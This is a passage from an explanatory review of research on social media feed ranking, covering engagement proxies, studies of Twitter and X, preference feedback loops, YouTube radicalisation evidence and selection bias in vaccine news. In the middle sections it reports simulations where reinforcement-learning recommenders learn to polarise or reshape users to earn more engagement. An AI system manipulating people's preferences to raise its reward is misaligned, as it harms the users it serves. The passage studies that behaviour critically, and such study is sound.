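| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system improves the feed, which had given too little weight to revenue and engagement. A designer who checked at the midpoint would see good results and no reason to stop. After that, each further gain in the objective does more harm than good.

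The researchers prove that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. Otherwise the system could reduce that attribute further to gain more of one that the objective includes. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. The neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that an endless gain in one attribute can't make up for an endless loss in another. For example, if each point of revenue gained always took away exactly one point of well-being, the total would never change and the theorem would not apply.

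Real platforms change their objectives, as Facebook did in 2018 and X has done repeatedly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly updating the objective can, in theory, keep optimisation beneficial. Another remedy is to limit how hard the system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several that discuss this remedy. For feeds, the theorems are best read as a warning against leaving a score unchanged, even a successful one.

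### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their personalised feed without showing them the tweets. At the same time, the team collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions its author expressed, the emotions they felt, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it was hostile to the other side, and reported how it made them feel about each side.

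Earlier studies had found that angry posts attract more engagement, but many had not accounted for whom people follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one controls for this, and asking people whether they want such tweets checks whether they simply prefer the angrier posts.

The effects below are in standard deviations of the chronological feed. By a common convention in psychology, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

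| Outcome | Effect of engagement-based ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
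| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows bear most directly on whether engagement is a good proxy. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ranked selection, so engagement carries some information about what they want. For political tweets, the preference reversed. In the terms of the worked example, pull seems to make the selection worse for political tweets but not for the feed as a whole. The ranked feed also made readers a little happier (0.12), as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted that it would reduce the negative emotions, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back.

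They then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. From about twenty tweets per person, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets expressed more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than those selected by Twitter's own ranking. They were also less partisan and less hostile.

The new selection had a drawback, however. Nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new selection also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

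The pool had only twenty tweets, and ranking by engagement had already selected about half of them. People might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents if the pool had included more. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the survey made them consider every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past.

### Values and replies on X

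A feed that conflicts with what a person cares about is a more serious problem than a tweet they dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a conflict among 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants completed a questionnaire on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model trained on human judgements identified the values expressed in the posts. The researchers then compared posts from followed accounts that reached the "For You" feed with those that did not.

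Their measure is a rank correlation between two orderings of the values, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, so people had chosen accounts that suited them. The correlation with the values that the ranking amplified was weakly negative, at −0.15. The next table breaks this down by party and compares it with what users did themselves.

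| Correlation of users' stated values with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, amplification was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The mismatch for Democrats and the difference between the parties therefore seem reliable. For Republicans, the ranking seems close to neutral.

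The researchers' explanation is that people like and repost what they agree with but often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but X's formula weighted them far more heavily than likes. A ranker that learns from replies would then show people more of the posts they argue with.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The data on users' own engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people, and about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. The study is observational, and Epstein and colleagues write that the mechanism still needs causal testing.

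Another, simpler explanation is that X shows everyone more right-leaning material. Posts with high engagement across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A later audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), found that the "For You" feed amplified right-leaning content regardless of the user's politics, by more than 22% for left-leaning users. That would produce a mismatch for Democrats even if they never replied to anything. The audit also found 80% more toxic content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one for left-leaning users, and no significant difference for right-leaning users. Both explanations could be partly right.

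Press accounts claimed more than the paper found. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that posts draw more engagement from people who disagree with them than from people who agree. The paper found the opposite for likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) opens by claiming that X learns what people hate and shows them more of it, although the paper measured values, not hatred.

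404 Media also obtained the best evidence for the replies explanation. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in response that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait and that the company had known this. He said that in July 2026 X multiplied the reply predictor by 15 for friends' posts, and that ragebait fell to about a tenth of its previous level. Bier was describing his own product, so the size of the improvement needs independent confirmation, but he had little reason to invent the problem. If he is right, X has since changed the ranking that the 2024 correlations describe.

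### A general theory of the mismatch

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, proposes that one mismatch underlies political polarisation, poor mental health among teenagers and several other problems. She argues that recommenders are built to predict behaviour, and that fast emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less between people. A system that gets better at prediction therefore learns mostly about these reactions. Feedback between users and the system strengthens the effect, and across millions of people it produces results that nobody chose. She calls this *functional* misalignment because the systems perform as designed.

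Lerman supports this theory with other people's findings and presents it as a framework with a research agenda. She acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health, which means there may be no effect for the theory to explain.

Her first step is the easiest to test, and the results so far don't fit it neatly. If fast behaviour were the problem, likes should conflict with people's values more than replies do, because tapping "like" takes a moment and writing a reply takes some effort. On X, replies conflicted more. But an angry reply may still be impulsive, so the time an action takes is only a rough measure of how much thought went into it.

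People apparently favour their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. Earlier work on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement showed people more of their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did, but Milli and colleagues found the reverse for political groups. A system that learned only from people's considered judgements would therefore still favour their own political side.

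### Whether to believe what people say

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Saying you want serious journalism is easy and makes you look good, and a person who says so but reads about celebrities may simply prefer celebrity news. On this view, the studies above measure how far people's tastes differ from their self-image, and a platform that ranked content by survey answers would flatter its users but bore them.

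To reduce this pressure to look good, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to put together a feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. The participants favoured accuracy and diversity, but they also left room for entertaining posts that suited the person. This only partly answers the objection, because people may well be more high-minded on behalf of others than for themselves. The interviews also can't show how common the gap is, because the study deliberately excluded people who did not have one.

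A better test is to give people what they say they want and see how they feel afterwards. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles. They trained one recommender on the "actual" answers and another on the "ideal" answers. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten, chosen by one of the recommenders or at random. The two recommenders' choices typically differed in the way that a story about a paternity scandal differs from advice on personal finance.

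Among the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders disagreed, 52% chose to read the "actual" recommendation and 40% chose the "ideal" one. Regardless of their choice, everyone then read their article, gave ratings from 1 to 7, and named a price for the service.

| Rating | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
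| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | 1.84 | 2.19 |

After reading, people enjoyed the worthy choice less than the tempting one, as the objection predicts, but they still thought it had done them more good. Both recommenders beat the random choice on every measure, so the more tempting recommendations were far from worthless. The experiment doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because people's sense of being better off is also self-reported, and someone who thinks well of financial advice before reading it may think well of having read it. Nobody had to pay the price they named, and each person read only one article.

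Evidence from behaviour avoids relying on people's descriptions of their ideal selves. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song offered phone users a way to limit their future screen time. People used it, and their screen time fell substantially. Someone whose scrolling already reflected what they wanted would have no reason to restrict it. Choosing a limit also reveals a preference, which conflicts with the one revealed by scrolling. *Digital Addiction* attributes part of social media use to a lack of self-control. This supports the view that users have conflicting preferences, although the evidence concerns how long people scroll, not which posts they want.

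Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a service. That would be odd if the answers reflected only vanity. But few people answer surveys, while everyone who scrolls leaves a record, so engagement still dominates the ranking score.

People can also sincerely want something that is bad for public debate. The participants who asked for less hostile tweets mostly ended up with fewer attacks on their own side. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users who set the weight of each value got feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", in which people see only what fits their existing values.

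## How ranking, users and content producers change one another

A feed learns from the people who use it, and those people are reacting to what the feed has already chosen for them. Lerman, whose theory of misalignment depends on this feedback, describes a loop that runs from behaviour to data, to the algorithm, to exposure and back to behaviour. In the town feed, one turn of the loop might go like this:

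1. The feed puts the council quarrel first and the new library thirtieth.
2. Forty people reply to the quarrel. Most of them stop scrolling before they reach the library.
3. The log records forty replies to the quarrel and two likes for the library.
4. Engineers retrain the model on the log, and it now predicts more replies for quarrels and few likes for libraries.
5. The next quarrel starts with a higher score than the last one did.

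The problem starts with the platform's log of how users react to posts. If a post about libraries gets two likes, that could mean that people don't care about libraries or that hardly anyone saw the post. Engineers can correct for the post's position in the feed, but no correction can recover the reactions of people who never saw it. To learn how they would react, the platform has to show the post to some of them and risk losing engagement.

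Feedback also fixes some of the model's mistakes. If the model overrates a post, people ignore it and its score falls. But if a post is underrated, few people see it, so there is little evidence that its score should be higher.

The loop can also have lasting effects on users. In an experiment on X, people who switched off the algorithm kept following accounts they had found through it.

### Eight histories of the same songs

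When people can see what others have chosen, being popular makes an item more popular. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener downloads one of them with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first listener's choice raises one song's share from 50% to 67%, but the thousandth listener's choice moves the shares by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shares therefore settle at a split that depends on luck, with every split equally likely. In half of all runs, one song ends up with at least three-quarters of the downloads.

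Because the history of a real chart can't be rerun to see whether another song might have won, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) ran several histories at once. On a website called MusicLab, 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned a fifth of visitors to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. The study used the independent group's downloads to measure the songs' quality, because nobody in that group could copy anyone else.

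The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, much like a feed ranked by popularity.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so small numbers alone don't explain the variation. Both effects were stronger in the ranked version. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Better songs did do better on average, so Lerman goes too far in writing that quality poorly predicted popularity.

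Comparisons between the two versions are less reliable than comparisons within each, because Salganik and colleagues recruited from different parts of a teen website the second time, and the share of female participants rose from 36% to 74%. At least half the participants downloaded nothing, so each world's chart was based on only about 830 downloads in the first version and 1,010 in the second. However, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports similar results with 2,930 older participants.

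*Leading the Herd Astray*, a further experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity and showed the false counts to new visitors. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

In MusicLab, a download count beside each song was enough to produce both effects, without machine learning or personalisation. A model that treats likes and downloads as independent votes for quality will therefore underestimate the uncertainty in its quality estimates, especially for items of middling quality.

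### Users who become easier to please

MusicLab's visitors influenced one another's choices. A recommender might also change what people want. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains that a system can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. It can change an individual's interests or who uses the service. A news site that promotes inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, and its predictions for the remaining readers will then look better.

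A system has an incentive to do this if its objective counts future engagement. Such systems usually rely on reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a sequence of actions. The *horizon* is how far ahead the system counts rewards. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues cite work on such recommenders at YouTube and Meta.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a small simulation in which a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. At first, a strongly left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each right-wing article makes this user more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%.

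At the starting rate, 30 left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that ten right-wing articles were enough to push the user to the limit. Those ten would earn one click and the next 20 left-wing articles would earn 15, so annoying the user first would earn 16 clicks, four more than showing only left-wing articles.

The trained system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on, the second quarter showing articles from the other side, and the rest showing articles the user now agreed with more strongly. It used this strategy on left-wing and right-wing users but not on centrists, whom it could not polarise.

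The researchers programmed the polarising effect into their simulated users, based loosely on evidence that exposure to opponents can harden people's views. A much simpler recommender, which tried sources at random for a third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one, did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training still kept arriving at the harmful strategy. The simpler recommender's result also suggests that, at least in this simulation, a company would lose little by ruling that strategy out.

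*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared systems with different horizons. The simulated users behaved less randomly when they held certain preferences, so a system could get more engagement from people who moved towards those preferences. The table shows the total engagement per user and what the same items would have been worth to the user under other preferences.

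| Preferences used to value the items | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Those the user started with | 2.0 | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| Those the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.0 | −1.1 | 4.6 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but its users ended up consuming things they would not earlier have valued at all. The penalised system's objective included the measures in the lower two rows, so its good results on them are unsurprising. Its engagement was almost 30% lower, a loss the researchers describe as slight. They also warn against freezing people's tastes, since preferences change for good reasons too.

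### Why a short horizon is not enough

A curation system can change people even without an incentive to do so, because people respond to what they see. One obvious remedy, rewarding the system only for the next click, removes the incentive but may not prevent the change. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the short-horizon system pushed users towards the same preferences as the long-horizon one, though less strongly.

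Krueger and colleagues found a less obvious problem. In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses the program half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. Always cooperating therefore earns more, but a program that counts only the present round should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Each program still learned only from the present round, but the programs now often cooperated, because copies that happened to cooperate did better and were kept.

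When companies run A/B tests for several weeks and keep the version with the most engagement, they can favour whichever version changes its users most profitably, even if each version optimises only for the next click. Population-based training similarly keeps the best-performing of several programs. In a simulated news recommender, it made predictions more accurate sooner and made users' interests drift further. Moving the programs between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own influence, worked in simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

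All these results come from simulations in which the researchers chose how preferences change. They show that ordinary training methods can find and use such an incentive if it exists. The evidence from people concerns smaller effects. In laboratory studies, seeing a false story made it seem more accurate later, and a displayed rating pulled viewers' own ratings of a programme towards it. Neither finding shows that a working platform has learned to change its users, and in 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how often this happens in practice.

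### Producers who follow the score

People who make content can see which of their posts do well and make more like them. The Wall Street Journal reported that in autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded divisive material. He pointed to a BuzzFeed post about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care were struggling.

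There is evidence that feedback changes how ordinary users post, too. William Brady and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Those who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. The researchers found the same pattern in experiments with 240 people, in which they controlled the feedback. Ranking that gives outraged posts a larger audience would presumably strengthen this effect, although likes produce it even without ranking.

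The supply of content can change even if no producer changes how they write. If a ranking favours quarrelsome writers, they gain followers and income, and some of the others stop writing.

Platforms can easily miss these effects when they test a new formula. If a company tries it on 1% of users, producers have no reason to adapt, because the old formula still ranks posts for the other 99%. The test therefore only shows how the new formula ranks posts made under the old one. Comparisons with a chronological feed, such as the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, have the same problem, because people wrote many of the posts in both feeds with the ranked one in mind.

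A new formula can also replace one bad incentive with another. Ranking by views had rewarded misleading titles, so in 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people spent more time watching. That gave creators a reason to make longer videos, whether or not they had more to say.

### Does YouTube lead viewers to extremes?

The best-known claim about a feedback loop is that YouTube leads viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones, down a "rabbit hole". The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci popularised it in a New York Times column in 2018. After she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube offered her white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. In 2019 Kevin Roose reported in the same newspaper on Caleb Cain, a young man who had drifted to the far right while watching YouTube. Cain's viewing history contained more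 than 12,000 videos.

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues then found a similar pattern on a large scale. They used more than 70 million comments to follow people between channels, and saw many move from milder channels to the alt-right. But the comments do not show what led people to move, and the recommendations the team collected did not take any viewer's history into account.

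Records of what people watched give less support to the claim. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) examined the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Viewers of far-right channels were a small and stable share of the news audience, and the team found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused their viewing. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) combined browsing records with a survey of 1,181 people. Most views of extremist channels came from a small group of people, who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites, and people who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for such videos.

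Neither study could show what the same person would have watched without the recommender. In 2024, Hosseinmardi and another team addressed this with "counterfactual bots". Several automated accounts first watched the videos that a real user had watched. One then continued with that user's choices, while the others clicked on YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with viewing that was less partisan than the users' own choices, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos.

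In a less reassuring audit, Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts and found that YouTube recommended videos that matched an account's politics. As an account followed the recommendations, a growing share of them came from conspiracy, alt-right and similar channels, especially for accounts on the far right. That share never exceeded 2.5%, but more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one such video. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme overall.

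Both bot studies and Chen's survey came after YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend less "borderline" content, so they can't show that Tufekci was wrong about 2018. Only the older browsing records cover that period, and an average over 300,000 people could hide a few like Cain. Subscriptions are also an imperfect sign of independent choice, because a recommendation may have introduced the viewer to the channel years before.

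Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the next step, whether what people watch changes what they believe. They built a video site resembling YouTube and, in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, made its recommendations balanced or slanted. Some sequences were designed to imitate a rabbit hole. The changes affected what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. However, the exposure was short, and the theory concerns months or years.

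This evidence suggests that YouTube supplies people who already want extreme material with more of it, and rarely turns ordinary viewers into extremists. These findings may not apply to TikTok, whose feed depends much less on subscriptions. The European Commission is investigating whether TikTok has "rabbit hole" effects.

### Similar faults in a simulated network

If viewers' own choices explain so much, a network might go wrong even without a sophisticated ranking system. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested this with 500 simulated users. They based each one on a respondent to an American election survey and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, decide what the user would post, repost and follow. Over 10,000 steps, three familiar problems appeared:

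- Users mostly followed their own political side. The researchers' index of partisan sorting averaged −0.84, which means that about 92% of ties stayed within a group.
- A tenth of users had 75–80% of the followers, and a tenth of posts got 90% of the reposts.
- More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of only 0.11.

The simulation didn't quite test the paper's conclusion that these faults can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation, because the basic model already had a simple form of engagement-based ranking. Each user saw ten posts at a time, and five of them were popular posts from accounts the user did not follow.

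The version that showed those five posts in chronological order is a better test. The most-followed user had 56 followers, down from 203. Inequality of followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51 on the Gini scale (0 means equal shares and 1 means that one user has everything). Partisan sorting did not fall, and the link between extreme views and influence grew stronger. The researchers suggest that extreme posts may stand out more against a neutral background.

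They also tried five other changes, including showing more posts from political opponents, which had little effect. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened the link between partisanship and influence and reduced same-side ties to about 87%, but it concentrated attention on slightly fewer users.

Language models may exaggerate how partisan people are, and a simulation that reproduces familiar complaints about social media is only weak evidence that the real problems have the same cause. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a study with a Meta co-author, offers some support for simulating users with language models. Its 13,835 simulated users responded to extra news posts in the same direction as people had in a comparable experiment, though this is a much easier test than predicting how a whole network will grow.

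If the simulation is accurate, the faults have different causes. Ranking by popularity caused much of the inequality, while partisan sorting came from whom users chose to follow and would probably persist under a different formula. Larooij and Törnberg blame the way reposts spread emotional reactions and help people find new accounts to follow. This makes the ranking formula less responsible, but not necessarily the company, which also designed the repost button.

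## How accurate items can add up to a false picture

People use feeds to judge things they can't count for themselves, such as how angry their town is or how risky a new vaccine is. They treat the posts on the screen as a sample of what is out there. If some kinds of post are more likely than others to reach the screen, the sample is biased. This difference between the items shown and all the items that exist is a *selection effect*. It is the same for the reader whether the ranking formula, the repost button or other users caused it.

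### The arithmetic of a biased sample

Suppose a share π of all posts are hostile, and a hostile post is *k* times as likely as any other post to appear in a feed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the share of the feed that is hostile:

**hostile share of the feed = kπ / (kπ + 1 − π)**

If 50 of 1,000 posts are hostile, π is 5%. If the feed shows 10% of the ordinary posts and 80% of the hostile ones, *k* is 8. The reader sees 95 ordinary posts and 40 hostile ones, so about 30% of the feed is hostile. All 135 posts are genuine and name their authors correctly.

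The table gives the hostile share of the feed for other values.

| Hostile share of all posts (π) | *k* = 2 | *k* = 8 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 30% | 51% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% | 83% |

Reading more posts makes the reader more confident but no closer to the true share, π. With *k* at 8 and π at 5%, someone who has read 20 posts might have found anywhere from 10% to 50% of them hostile. After 2,000 posts, the hostile share they have seen will almost certainly be within about two points of 30%.

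A *k* of 8 can result from several smaller effects, because the effects of successive stages multiply. If people with a hostile opinion are twice as likely to post it, others are twice as likely to pass it on, and the ranker doubles its chances again, the opinion is eight times as likely to reach the reader. In the audit of X that used AI agents, the ranked feed contained 80% more toxic content than the chronological one for left-leaning users, which corresponds to a *k* of roughly 2 if toxic posts are rare. That is the effect of ranking alone, because a chronological feed already includes the first two stages. Comparing the two feeds therefore understates how far the ranked feed is from what people in general think.

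### What people do about missing information

In theory, a reader who knew the selection rule and reasoned perfectly could undo the distortion and form an accurate picture of the town, however quarrelsome the feed. If a share *s* of the feed is hostile, inverting the formula gives π = s / (s + k(1 − s)), so someone who sees 30% and knows that *k* is 8 can calculate that the true share is about 5%.

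But the reader needs to know *k*. A reader who assumed it was 4 would estimate about 10%, and one who assumed 16 would estimate under 3%. X's published weights alone aren't enough to determine *k*.

People often fail to make the correction even when they know the rule. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this at a laboratory of the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. The procedure had three steps:

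1. The participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100.
2. The computer showed all the remaining numbers on the side the participant had guessed. If there were fewer than three of these, it added others at random to make three.
3. The participant estimated the average and earned more for an accurate answer.

Participants first had to pass a test on these rules, so they could work out that, if they had guessed "above", any number they hadn't seen was below 100 and was 70 on average.

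In one round, the first number was 150 and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. These four average 130. With 70 for each of the two missing numbers, the best estimate is 110, which happened to be the true answer. A control group that saw the same four numbers and two 70s gave an average answer of 110. Participants who had to think of the missing numbers for themselves gave an average of 119.

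Across all eight rounds, the typical error was about half what it would have been if participants had completely ignored the missing numbers. This average combines people who fully corrected for the missing numbers with people who didn't correct at all. About half of the participants answered consistently enough to classify, and 87% of those fell into one of these two groups.

Enke also looked into why people made the mistake. When asked directly, almost 80% could give the right average for numbers on one side of 100, so most could do the arithmetic. When a hint on the screen told people to pay attention to the numbers not shown, the average error fell from 50% to 30% of what complete neglect would produce. Without the hint, people apparently hadn't thought of the missing numbers. They neglected them more when the visible numbers were harder to add up, although the missing ones were no harder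 to infer. Practising on six earlier problems, with the true answer after each, made no difference. In an earlier version of the study, participants saw the answers of two other people and mostly kept their own.

The correction was unusually easy in the laboratory because the rule was simple and everyone knew it. Users of a real feed do not know the rule or how many posts are missing. However, people outside the laboratory often have other evidence. Someone who reads about quarrels at the council also walks through the town, talks to neighbours and may notice that people there are not arguing. Selection is probably most misleading about things people know only from the screen, such as what supporters of the other party are like or how often a vaccine harms someone.

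### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Science, 2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand compared the harm done by falsehoods with the harm done by stories that fact-checkers had not flagged. They reasoned that an item's effect depends on how much it persuades each viewer and how many people see it. Research on misinformation had mostly neglected the second factor.

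VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two experiments that measured persuasion. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked, and said before and after how willing they were to have a COVID-19 vaccine. On average, one false item lowered that willingness by 1.5 percentage points, but the effect varied considerably between items. The second experiment tested 90 widely shared articles about the vaccine in the same way, with 10,122 people.

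Other participants rated how surprising, plausible, familiar and politically slanted the headlines were, and how strongly they suggested the vaccine was harmful. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted a headline's effect. Headlines from mainstream and low-quality sites did not differ significantly in their effect. False headlines did more damage, but falsity no longer mattered once the researchers controlled for the suggestion of harm.

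They then used ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of 13,206 links about the vaccine that circulated on Facebook from January to March 2021. Facebook supplied the view counts. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false, out of context or a mixture received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%.

Such a small audience limited the harm flagged items could do. Facebook had 233 million American users, so 8.7 million views come to roughly one view for every 27 people. At 1.5 points per view, flagged items would have lowered willingness to get vaccinated by about 0.06 points per user. Iyer (2024) reports in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* that the researchers themselves estimated a drop of 0.05 points from flagged items and just over 2 points, 46 times as much, from unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine.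 Each unflagged story was less persuasive than a flagged one, but people saw unflagged stories far more often.

The most viewed link was a respected news outlet's story about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The headline implied that the vaccine was responsible. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who scroll past a headline never open the article.

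This harm comes partly from the item, because its headline suggested more than the article supported. Better wording would have helped, and Rand advises journalists to ask whether a headline is likely to leave readers with inaccurate beliefs. But even a perfectly worded story about one death leaves out the people who had the vaccine and were fine. Suppose one in 500 healthy people of a certain age dies each year. If a million of them get an injection of water, about 77 will die within two weeks by coincidence. Journalists could write a true story about each death, but nobody would write one about the 999,923 people who survived.

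How far one should trust the 46-fold difference depends on several assumptions:

- **Willingness is not behaviour.** The experiments measured what people said straight after reading. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have had the vaccine if nobody had seen the sceptical stories. A fall of 2.3 points among 233 million users would be 5.4 million people, so they presumably allowed for some of the willing never getting round to it.
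- **The survey made people look.** Participants had a headline put in front of them and then answered questions about it. Someone scrolling past the same headline may hardly take it in, although this affects flagged and unflagged items alike.
- **Effects may not add up.** Summing over millions of views assumes that a person's tenth worrying headline does about as much as the first. If it does less, the total for unflagged stories is too high, because those are the ones people saw repeatedly.
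- **Reassuring stories don't count.** The estimate covers only links that the model predicted would put people off. Others may have made people more willing, so it doesn't give the net effect of vaccine news on Facebook.
- **The data cover only links.** They leave out photographs, videos and plain text, where falsehoods may have been more or less common. The researchers regard their total as a lower bound for this reason.

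Fact-checking did have some effect. VaccineNation reports that flagged links had few views partly because Facebook pushed them down the feed. But flagged links would have needed roughly 400 million views to do as much harm as the unflagged ones, so demotion is unlikely to explain the whole difference in harm.

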